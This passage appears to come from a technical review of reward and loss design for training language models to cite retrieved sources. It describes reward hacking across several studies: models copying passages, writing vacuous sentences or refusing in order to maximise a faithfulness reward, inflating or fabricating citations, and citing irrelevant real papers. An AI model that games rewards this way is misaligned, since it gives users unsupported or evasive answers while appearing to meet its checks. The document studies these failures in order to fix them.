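Correct labels can cause the same conflict when they are transferred to a different answer. An example answer might give the date first and cite [1], while the model names the designer first. If software transfers the labels by sentence position, the designer sentence gets the label [1], and the citation loss penalises the model for citing the correct source. A sampled answer needs labels for its own claims. An entailment checker can attach them, as it does in AGREE, but if the same checker also computes the faithfulness penalty, its mistakes will affect both the penalty and the citation loss.

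### How the weights decide which answer wins

Suppose the model has sampled three responses to the Harrow Bridge question, and both source terms have the same weight $w$. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Answer loss | Citation loss | Penalty | Total, $w=1$ | Total, $w=3$ | Total, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both questions in its own words | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.95 |
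| Copies [1] word for word | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Refuses to answer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The copy leaves out the designer, but its citation is easy to predict and the checker gives a probability near 1 that [1] supports it. The refusal contains no citations or claims, and the developer has set both source terms to 0 in that case.

The total is $0.2 + 0.55w$ for the full answer and $0.9 + 0.06w$ for the copy. The copy has the lower total when $w$ is above 0.7/0.49, or about 1.43, and above 3.27 even the refusal has a lower total than the full answer. Only the weight has changed, and the full answer may be perfectly faithful. Its penalty of 0.15 could mean only that the checker assigns less confidence to a paraphrase than to a copy.

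If the three responses form a group in GRPO, with the negative total as the reward, the effect on training is as follows.

| Response | Advantage, $w=1$ | Advantage, $w=3$ | Advantage, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +0.89 | −0.51 | −1.26 |
| Copy | +0.51 | +1.40 | +1.19 |
| Refusal | −1.40 | −0.89 | +0.07 |

At a weight of 3, training already makes the full answer less probable. At 5, it makes the refusal slightly more probable.

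The developer could apply a fixed penalty to refusals. With a penalty of 0.5, the refusal's total for $w = 5$ would be 4.5, well above the full answer's. But the copy would still have the best total, and training would favor refusal less when the passages contain no answer.

### Adding up rewards

Several systems replace the citation loss with a reward for correct citations and add it to a reward for the content. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which LLaMA-2-7B gains 0.2 points for each expected fact in its answer and loses 0.2 for each missing one. The model also gains or loses 0.2 for each sentence, depending on whether the cited passages entail it, and for each citation, depending on whether it meets ALCE's precision rule.

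By these rules, the full answer on Harrow Bridge earns 1.2 points and the copy 0.4. But each additional sentence with a single supporting citation adds 0.4, whether or not the user asked for the information. The copy could therefore reach 1.2 points without including the designer's name, by adding "The Harrow ferry stopped in 1932 [3]" and "Construction of Harrow Bridge began in 1929 [2]".

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing one part of the reward. For each dataset separately, they sampled answers, selected the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model on them. One of the datasets, QAMPARI, consists of questions whose answers are lists. The numbers below are the percentage of expected facts found and ALCE's citation recall.

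| Rewards | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and citations | 40.2 / 77.7 | 17.5 / 20.6 | 11.9 / 61.3 |
| Facts only | 41.3 / 49.5 | 23.1 / 16.0 | 13.6 / 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 / 79.4 | 12.6 / 20.3 | 11.2 / 62.9 |

On ASQA, removing the citation rewards lowered citation recall by 28 points and raised the score on facts by about one point. Removing the fact reward made little difference on ASQA and ELI5, but on QAMPARI the share of facts found fell by almost 5 points. The conflict therefore seems stronger for questions that need many separate facts. Padding was not a serious problem here, since answers on ASQA grew only from 51 to 56 tokens on average without the fact reward.

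The position of the rewards also mattered. Huang and colleagues placed the reward for each citation at its closing bracket, for each sentence at its last token and for facts at the end of the answer, and compared this with a single total reward for the whole answer. With selection followed by reinforcement learning, the separate rewards gave a citation precision of 76.3 on ASQA and 60.2 on ELI5, compared with 69.4 and 50.6 for the single total. The selection step also differed, because the separate rewards let the software compare candidates after every sentence.

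The same entailment model selected the answers and graded the results, so some of the gains may reflect mistakes it made in both steps. When Huang and colleagues checked 30 answers from the fully trained model by hand, 63 per cent of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages and 32 per cent were irrelevant citations. In the other 5 per cent, the model had the right fact but the wrong passage number, which is the mistake a citation loss targets most directly. The sample is small, but it suggests that choosing citation markers better would have fixed few of the remaining errors.

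More recent systems give the content a larger share of the reward. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports, using the reward

$$R = 0.5R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2R_{\text{format}} + 0.2R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1R_{\text{search}}$$

The rubric lists criteria for each question, such as facts the report should contain, and a language model scores how well the report meets each one. The citation part measures how well the cited sources support each claim. The other parts reward the right format and enough searching.

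Suppose the full answer on Harrow Bridge scores 1 on the rubric and 0.8 on citations, while the copy scores 0.5 and 1. The rubric and citation parts give the full answer 0.66 points and the copy 0.45. The copy would score higher only if the weight on citations rose from 0.2 to more than 1.25. Such a calculation is much easier when every part stays between 0 and 1 than when a loss has no upper limit.

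During reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9 to 91.5, its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 and its coverage of the benchmark's own rubrics from 78.4 to 86.4. The citations improved without the content getting worse. But Zhu and colleagues kept the reward weights the same when they compared different rubrics, so the comparison does not show how much the citation reward contributed.

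A good rubric can also partly replace the faithfulness penalty. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts with plausible errors in each of 750 reports, then checked whether a judge with a rubric scored the original higher. It did so for 93.9 per cent of the pairs when the rubric was built from collected evidence, and for 86.8 per cent when a model wrote the rubric after seeing the question and running searches for it.

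*DR Tulu* describes a way to penalise copying directly. During training, a language model compares sampled reports and writes new criteria, some with negative weights. One could target copying passages word for word to raise citation precision. The rubric score is the weighted sum of the judge's scores divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the date and the designer each have a weight of 1 and copying has −1, the full answer on Harrow Bridge scores 1 and the copy scores 0.

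### Weights that select the examples

Developers can also use weights to choose training examples and leave the loss itself unchanged. Trust-Align, which comes from Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, works this way. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and ran it on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. About 41,000 of the responses contained at least one of five kinds of error, and each of these responses got a severity score:

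$$e = 0.5\,r + 0.5\,a + 0.34\,(1 - \text{precision}) + 0.26\,(1 - \text{recall}) + 0.40\,(1 - \text{correctness})$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refused a question that the documents answer, and $a$ is 1 if it answered a question that they do not. Precision and recall refer to the citations. For example, "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1][2]. Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [3]" has the right facts, a citation precision of 1/3 and a citation recall of 1/2, so its severity is 0.36. An unjustified refusal alone adds 0.5 to the severity.

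Song and colleagues used the worse half of the responses as the dispreferred answers. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by combining the known facts with correct citations. If the documents contained no answer, the preferred response was a refusal. The researchers trained models on these pairs with DPO, which changes the probability of citation markers along with the rest of the answer but doesn't weight them separately, whereas DetailDPO has a term specifically for quotations.

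To evaluate the models, Song and colleagues introduced Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores. The answer correctness score counts only facts that the documents contain. The refusal score measures whether the model answers the questions it can answer from the documents and refuses the others. The citation score combines ALCE's recall and precision.

DPO gave a higher Trust-Score than supervised fine-tuning in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-3-8B on ASQA, the citation score rose from 81.0 to 88.3 and answer correctness from 52.4 to 53.9. Compared with FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite, Trust-Align's citation score was 22 points higher, but its answer correctness was 8 points lower. The Trust-Align model answered 56 per cent of the questions and the FRONT model answered 99 per cent, although the documents contained answers to only 64 per cent. Song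 and colleagues point out that the correctness score favours models that rarely refuse.

The kinds of error were also hard to treat separately. When Song and colleagues removed the training pairs for factual errors, LLaMA-2-7B's citation score on ELI5 fell from 48.4 to 38.3. Removing the pairs for citation errors lowered it only to 42.8. A weight meant to reduce factual errors can therefore affect citation quality more than one meant to reduce citation errors.

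### Gates

A gate gives a response credit for one quality only if the response passes a test of another. Ground-GRPO, the method of Sim and colleagues, counts a citation only if its statement contains a correct answer. With 0.5 points for each correct statement and another 0.5 for its correct citation, the full answer on Harrow Bridge earns 2 points, the copy 1 and the refusal 0. The well-cited sentence about the ferry earns nothing. Even if the citation points were multiplied by ten, the copy would earn half as much as the full answer, whereas in the weighted sum a larger weight made the copy win.

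Strict gates can leave a weak model with no reward signal. If only 5 per cent of a model's responses pass, two thirds of all groups of eight contain no passing response, and every advantage in those groups is 0. Ground-GRPO has a strict gate for format. The model must put its reasoning and its answer each inside its own pair of tags, and a response that fails to do so gets no points for facts or citations. It still gets partial credit for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, so the model can learn the format.

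The results varied between models. In instruction mode, where the model answers without reasoning first, Ground-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's citation score on ASQA from 74.74 to 87.97 and its refusal score from 41.97 to 66.67. For the smaller Qwen3-4B in the same mode, answer correctness fell from 62.50 to 51.25 and Trust-Score from 58.19 to 55.53. Trust-Score is an average, so Qwen3-4B's citation score can be calculated from the other figures. It still rose, from about 69.5 to 74.9.

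The reward may explain part of the loss. A wrong citation cancels the points for a correct statement, so a model that can state a fact correctly but can't reliably cite its source may gain little from including it.

The trade-off was larger when Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO to a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained on Trust-Align data. On ASQA, the model's citation score rose from 77.0 to 94.9, while its answer correctness fell from 63.2 to 47.6. Trust-Score, an average that includes both measures, rose only from 68.4 to 68.5. Sim and colleagues suspect that the strict reward taught the model to give only one or two safe answers. They add that ASQA requires exact wording, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. On ELI5, which has longer answers, the same extra training improved both citations and correctness.

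Removing the deduction for wrong citations also affected the two models differently, although both then answered almost every question. Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, the score of a model that never refuses. Qwen3-4B, however, generally did slightly better on answer correctness and Trust-Score without the deduction. A weight that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even within the same family.

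### Training in stages

The developer can also change the objective during training. In the first stage, Ground-GRPO uses 300 questions answerable from the passages and rewards only facts, citations and format. In the second, it uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the passages, and adds points for refusals. A correct refusal earns up to 1 point. Attempting an answerable question earns 0.5 points in addition to those for facts and citations. Answering a question that is unanswerable from the passages earns nothing, even if the answer is correct.

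The following scores are for Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning, on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training. The passages contained answers to about 31 per cent of the questions.

| Training | Questions answered | Answer correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 83% | 40.3 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| Stage 1 only | 99% | 36.7 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
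| Stage 2 only | 81% | 38.9 | 45.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| Both stages | 53% | 39.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |

Stage 1 alone improved citations but made the model answer nearly every question. Training with both stages gave the best citations and refusals, with almost no loss of correctness compared with prompting. On ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, the two stages together beat stage 2 alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Sim and colleagues think rewarding every skill at once makes the signal too noisy for the model to learn them all.

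DR Tulu instead used its citation reward for only the first 650 steps of reinforcement learning. When its developers split one training run in two and kept the citation reward in only one branch, the two branches performed comparably, so they credit the rubrics with most of the improvement. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues list for DR Tulu, citation precision rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 90.6 after 1,000 steps, and was still 88.6 after 1,900 steps, long after the citation reward had ended.

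Likelihood training usually comes before the rewards. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on cited answers from ChatGPT. *DR Tulu* used 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and writing answers, and Zhu and colleagues used answers to 200 questions. In each case the loss covered the whole example without weighting citations separately, and the later rewards depended on the model's own answers. None of these systems combines a citation likelihood and an entailment penalty in the same update.

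The order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes a large difference. Sim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on Trust-Align data either before or after Ground-GRPO. On ASQA, fine-tuning first gave a Trust-Score of 64.3 and a citation score of 82.8, compared with 48.9 and 55.0 for the reverse order. They argue that fine-tuning gives the model a good enough starting point to earn rewards. Fine-tuning afterwards may also undo what the model learned from the rewards, because it raises the probability of the example answers regardless of that learning. In DR Tulu's tests, reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning on just 5 per cent of the examples than after none, and better still after fine-tuning on all of them.

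## What models learn when they are rewarded for supported sentences

The easiest way to write a sentence that the passages support is to copy one. Roit and colleagues already worried about this when they trained summarisation models on entailment scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models copy when they write long answers from retrieved passages. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts as supported, which is one minus the faithfulness penalty with a threshold of 0.5 for each sentence. The checker compares each sentence with all the passages, and the prompt forbids citation markers, so the results concern answer faithfulness, not the choice of citations.

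Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more consecutive words that also occur in the passages. They call every other sentence authored, meaning the model wrote it itself. In the Harrow Bridge example, "Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932" is copied because it matches passage [1] word for word, while "The bridge opened in 1932" is authored.

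### Why copying raises the reward

Suppose a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences is copied and the rest are self-written. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the self-written ones. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

A model can therefore raise its reward by making its own sentences more reliable, which increases $s_a$, or by copying more, which increases $\rho$. Copying more raises the reward whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model wrote itself.

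Before training, the checker rejected 15.3 per cent of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA, but only 4.2 per cent of those it copied. At these rates, the expected reward rises from 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences to 0.958 for one that is entirely copied. To gain as much without copying, the model would have to eliminate nearly three quarters of its own unsupported sentences.

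The checker's bias towards overlapping words explains only part of the gap. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 12.2 per cent of the sentences the models wrote in their own words contained errors, compared with 1.9 per cent of the copied ones. Copying does reduce unsupported statements. But a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, and it gives no evidence that the model can correctly state what a passage means.

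The five-word rule does not explain the gap either. Among self-written sentences, the checker accepted 91.4 per cent of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 74.8 per cent of the third that least resembled one. Copying can also increase without reinforcement learning. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the highest-reward one, the copied share rose for every model and every set of questions. Methods that fine-tune on the best-supported samples, such as AGREE, may therefore encourage copying too.

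### Shortcuts during training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. Their results for ASQA are below. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, and exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
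|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81 per cent of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Exact match fell by 18 points, which means many of the copied sentences did not contain the facts the question asked for.

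Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. After plain GRPO it copied only 4.6 per cent of its words, but its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." A question about who sang a particular song already implies that the song exists, so the checker accepts such a sentence as supported. The reward reached 99.8 and exact match fell to 0.5.

The usual defence is the KL penalty, the part of GRPO that discourages drift from the original model. Plain GRPO here means GRPO without it. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

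$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Pham and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$, so if two answers were equally probable at first and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimum makes that answer $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as probable as the other. A larger $\beta$ reduces this factor, but it does so whether the extra 0.1 came from copying or from better writing. In the experiment, the penalty kept copying at its original level. But the model refused more than twice as often, and its answers became shorter and contained more vacuous sentences.

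Pham and colleagues penalised copying directly by subtracting $\lambda c(y)$ from the reward, where $c(y)$ is the share of copied words. They set $\lambda$ to 0.071, the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in the model's own answers to the training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. The model then copied much less, but it refused to answer 64.5 per cent of the questions. A refusal contains no copied words, so it avoids the penalty. The checker must also have accepted most of the refusals, because the average reward could not otherwise have reached 92.

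DPO on pairs of the original model's answers, with the higher-reward answer preferred, also increased copying. Pham and colleagues then used only pairs in which the two answers' copied shares differed by at most two percentage points. Copying still rose by 6 points, perhaps because the preferred answers stayed closer to the passages in ways that the five-word rule does not detect.

All these runs give the answer term in the general objective a weight of zero. A reward for correct facts would discourage sentences like "A song was released" and copied sentences that don't answer the question. It would not discourage a model from copying the sentence that contains the right fact. Such a reward also doesn't guarantee correct answers, as Ground-GRPO's losses in correctness on ASQA show.

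### Crediting the sentences a model writes itself

Part of the problem lies in how GRPO distributes the reward. Suppose the model samples two answers to the Harrow Bridge question.

- Answer A: "Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. Harrow Bridge has a designer."
- Answer B: "The bridge opened in 1932. Its designer was Ada Lin. The bridge is made of steel."

The checker accepts both sentences of answer A, one copied and one vacuous, so A's reward is 1. It rejects the sentence about steel in answer B, so B's reward is 2/3. GRPO gives every token of A an advantage of +1 and every token of B an advantage of −1. Training then makes the copied and vacuous sentences more probable and B's two correct, self-written sentences less probable.

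Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in samples from the untrained models. They called a sentence grounded if it was self-written, not vacuous and supported by the passages. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have made 75.5 per cent of the grounded ones, 72.0 per cent of the copied ones and 58.8 per cent of the vacuous ones more probable. The advantage of the whole answer therefore barely distinguishes grounded sentences from copied ones.

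Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence $y_s$ earns the credit

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big), \qquad \phi(p) = \max\!\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

Here $c(y_s)$ is the share of the sentence's words that are copied, and $g$ is the checker's probability that the question $q$ or the passages $P$ support the sentence. The first factor gives a copied sentence no credit, and the second gives a vacuous sentence none. The last factor is 0 up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises to 1. A sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.26, and one with 0.95 gets 0.93.

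ASC then compares each credit with the mean credit of all the sentences in the group, across all the sampled answers:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the checker gives the two grounded sentences in answer B a probability of 0.95 each, the five credits are 0, 0, 0.93, 0.93 and 0. The grounded sentences each get an advantage of +1.22, and the other three each get −0.82.

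| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| "Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." (copied) | +1 | −0.82 |
| "Harrow Bridge has a designer." (vacuous) | +1 | −0.82 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | −1 | +1.22 |
| "Its designer was Ada Lin." | −1 | +1.22 |
| "The bridge is made of steel." (unsupported) | −1 | −0.82 |

A sentence that fails any test has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if at least one sentence in the group earns credit. A refusal also earns no credit if the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported.

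The copy test can also penalise good sentences. "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge" is the plainest way to name the designer, but it earns no credit because the same five words appear in the same order in passage [2]. "Its designer was Ada Lin" earns credit, although it tells the reader nothing more. ASC may therefore reward needless rewording of short facts.

### What changed with sentence-level credit

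Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on both sets and on three not used in training (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA), giving 20 combinations of model and question set. They kept the KL penalty for ASC. The sentence reward, one of the alternatives, also compares sentences with sentences, but it has no copy or vacuity test and gives every supported sentence the same credit.

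Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each sentence a model wrote itself. A second checker, also not used in training, counted the supported sentences of this kind in each answer. The table below gives averages over the five sets, with Qwen3.5-9B first in each cell and Llama-3.1-8B second.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported | Own supported sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
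|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 17.9% | 2.17 / 1.06 | 28.1% / 38.0% | 4.9% / 4.7% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% / 12.5% | 2.03 / 1.10 | 27.2% / 41.3% | 23.3% / 4.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% / 12.2% | 1.22 / 1.41 | 6.2% / 15.5% | 79.7% / 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% / 10.7% | 2.16 / 1.04 | 30.9% / 42.6% | 11.8% / 4.0% |
| ASC | 2.9% / 10.9% | 3.04 / 1.57 | 22.2% / 24.8% | 0.2% / 0.7% |

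Across the 20 combinations, ASC lowered the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38 per cent and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46 per cent. The number of unsupported self-written sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, so the error rate did not fall merely because there were more supported sentences. When copied sentences are included, the share of unsupported sentences fell in 18 combinations.

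ASC's main advantage is how much the model still writes. The sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate for three of the four models, but it increased copying everywhere. Pham and colleagues count a method as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 percentage points, or if length falls by more than 15 per cent. Among methods that take no shortcut, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 combinations. If rises of up to 10 points are allowed, ASC has the lowest error rate in eight, mostly because the sentence reward is no longer excluded. How much better ASC looks therefore depends on how serious a fault copying is.

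Pham and colleagues removed parts of ASC from Qwen3.5-9B's training to see what each one contributes. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2 to 33.3 per cent. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent. When they went back to one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote more supported sentences, 3.3 per answer instead of 3.0, but the error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

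The improvement does not depend on the checker used in training. Two held-out checkers accepted a larger share of self-written sentences from the ASC model than from the untrained model, one in all 20 combinations and the other in 19. People also checked one randomly chosen self-written sentence from each model for each of 250 ELI5 questions. They found that 24.8 per cent of the sentences from Llama-3.1-8B with ASC lacked support, compared with 33.2 per cent before training ($p = 0.01$). Gemma's figure for the same trained model and set was lower, at 17.4 per cent. A sentence counts as an error in the table only if Gemma rejects it with near certainty, so the error rates there are probably too low.

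The evidence on the quality of whole answers is weaker. Two language models judging the answers rated ASC's about equal to the untrained model's and better than those from the other training methods. After a correction for length, Gemma no longer rated ASC above GRPO with a KL penalty, although Pham and colleagues point out that this correction also removes credit for additional supported content. Human judges preferred ASC in 22 of 75 comparisons with the untrained model, preferred the untrained model in 12 and called the rest ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

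ASC also makes models answer too often. When an untrained model refused, Gemma classified the passages as lacking the answer 85 per cent of the time. After ASC training, the models answered most of those questions, and Gemma usually picked the original refusal over the new answer. Pham and colleagues suggest adding an objective for justified refusals, such as Trust-Align's.

The copy test can miss close paraphrase because it compares only words. A model could change one word in every five and the sentence would count as its own. There is little sign that this happened. ASC's own sentences were typically as close to the passages as the untrained model's, and it wrote fewer near-copies in 17 of the 20 combinations. But each alternative method had only one training run per model, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. Larger models write more reliable sentences of their own, so they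 might gain less from copying.

### The case for copying

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train models to copy more. They are concerned with fields such as rare diseases, where doctors and patients may not notice when a paraphrase changes a source's meaning. Quoting the source removes that risk, and readers can check a quotation with a text search instead of trusting an entailment checker.

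They measure copying in two ways. If $F$ is the set of copied fragments in an answer $A$, and $|\cdot|$ is the length in words or tokens, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

If a ten-word answer copies six words in a row from its source, its coverage is 0.6 and its density is 3.6. If it copies two separate runs of three words instead, its coverage is the same but its density falls to 1.8. In RAGTruth's answers from six models, higher coverage and density went with fewer hallucinations. Other differences between the models could explain this, but the sentence-level labels that Pham and colleagues examined in RAGTruth show the same pattern.

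Long and colleagues first use prompts to produce answers that copy heavily from the passages. The strictest prompt has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order. Another allows short connecting phrases, and the loosest has one model write and another criticise until the answer copies enough. They then filter out candidates that score badly for support, copying, relevance to the question or fluency, and a language model ranks the rest. They use the results as preference pairs for DPO. Unlike Pham and colleagues' reward, this selection would exclude a copied sentence that is irrelevant to the question.

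FaithEval tests whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they have already learned. After training on only 365 examples, Llama-3-8B chose the passage's answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent for the best competing method, which used 18,000 examples. On one part of another test, ConFiQA, it scored 83.6 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the best competitor that had not trained on that test.

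Copying alone may not have caused the improvement. Of the 365 training examples, 241 came from FaithEval, although Long and colleagues left them out of the test. When an example had a known answer, the software also attached that answer to the best copied response and wrong answers to other copied responses, so the training taught the model which answer to choose as well as how to word it. A model also scores well on FaithEval by following the passage even when the passage is wrong.

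The prompts also did well without training. With DeepSeek-V3, the average support score was 91.0 for the strictest prompt and 74.6 for a prompt that asked for citations. But the scores came from two entailment checkers, and under Pham and colleagues' decomposition, more copying should raise such scores even if the model understands the passages no better. The strictest prompt, but not the loosest, also produced less fluent text.

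Exact quotation suits some uses. A compliance officer would want the original words of a safety regulation, because replacing "shall" with "should" changes a duty into a recommendation. Pham and colleagues accept this and write that plain faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim text where a developer wants it. Their results suggest that this overstates what those rewards achieve, because the 14-word answers copied a lot and still left out many of the expected facts. A developer who wants quotations would also need to reward relevance, as Long and colleagues' selection does.

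Answers to "how" and "why" questions often have to combine several passages, and there may be no single sentence worth quoting. Pham and colleagues found that untrained models copied least and made the most mistakes on ELI5 and ExpertQA, where they had to write most of the answer themselves.

Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. A fair test would train the same models on the same questions both ways. People would then label every sentence, copied or not, and count how many of the requested points each answer gets right. The test should include questions whose passages contain no quotable answer. Long and colleagues believe that copying teaches a model to trust its passages. If so, the sentences the model writes itself should also improve on those questions. If those sentences don't improve, the lower error rate comes from the quotations, and a developer could get it by having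 software insert them.

The DPO run on ASQA suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model got better at writing supported sentences of its own. As copying rose, the share of self-written sentences that a held-out checker accepted went up from 82.5 to 91.0 per cent. But the share of answers without any self-written sentence also rose, from 15.4 to 37.2 per cent, so the model may instead have stopped writing the sentences it was most likely to get wrong.

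### Rewards for more citations or for real ones

Counting citations, or checking that the cited works exist, takes less work than checking that they support the text. Two studies examine what rewards based on these simpler checks might encourage. In both, models answered from memory, without retrieved passages, so they could invent sources. Software can prevent this when the list of passages is fixed.

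Naboulsi (2026) registered the hypotheses and methods for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* before collecting any data. In the main experiment, 12 versions of openly available models answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Some had been trained only on general text, and others had been trained further as assistants. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent for the assistant models. It lowered the share from 9 to 1 per cent for the models trained only on general text, mostly because they stopped citing altogether. When the prompt asked only for a longer answer, the share for the assistant models was about 45 per cent, so length does not explain most of the rise.

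A language model judged the citations behind these figures, and Naboulsi measured its errors against one person's labels. About a fifth of the citations it called fabricated were real, and it missed about a fifth of the fabrications. The exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are much larger than those errors would suggest. A later analysis with 15 models confirmed the rise for further-trained models. It also included an original model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 per cent when it was asked for citations, so the drop does not always occur.

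To test whether a careless reward would favour these answers, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether the sources existed. The further-trained model's answer scored higher in 86 per cent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance. The higher scores therefore came from the number of citations, and plausible names and formats added almost nothing.

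Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The registered prediction was that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real works, because a model can rarely recall them and would be most likely to invent something. But fabrication increased about as much for well-known works. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The models may also have been following the instruction to cite without being able to look anything up. Showing that a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results, which this study did not do.

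Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, did train on a citation reward. Software looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $N$ is the number of references and $k$ is the number of the answer's $|S|$ sentences that have no citation. An answer without references got −1. Goyal trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5 to 76.7 per cent at the best point in training, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287.

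Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but that score is too lenient. If every sentence has a citation, an answer scores below −1 whenever fewer than a third of its references are real. The model's average score was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so citing nothing would usually have scored higher. Yet the average number of references per answer rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. Possibly the model rarely or never sampled an answer without references, so GRPO had no such answers to reinforce.

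The share of the model's references that included a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, fell from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal regards this as more careful citing, since an invented DOI may lead to the wrong paper. But the software rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different title. If there was no DOI, it searched for similar titles and authors. Leaving out the DOI may therefore have made it easier for references to pass the check, and it makes them harder for readers to find.

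The trained model also cited well-known journals more often. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model cited a study on that subject before training. Afterwards, it cited more famous research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which did not address the question. The reward had no term for relevance, so a real paper counted the same whether or not it was on the right subject. Even so, the reward fell more on this question than on any other. With only 40 test questions and one run per training set-up, it is unclear how often training leads the model to cite irrelevant papers in this way.

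## Whether the model used the sources it cites

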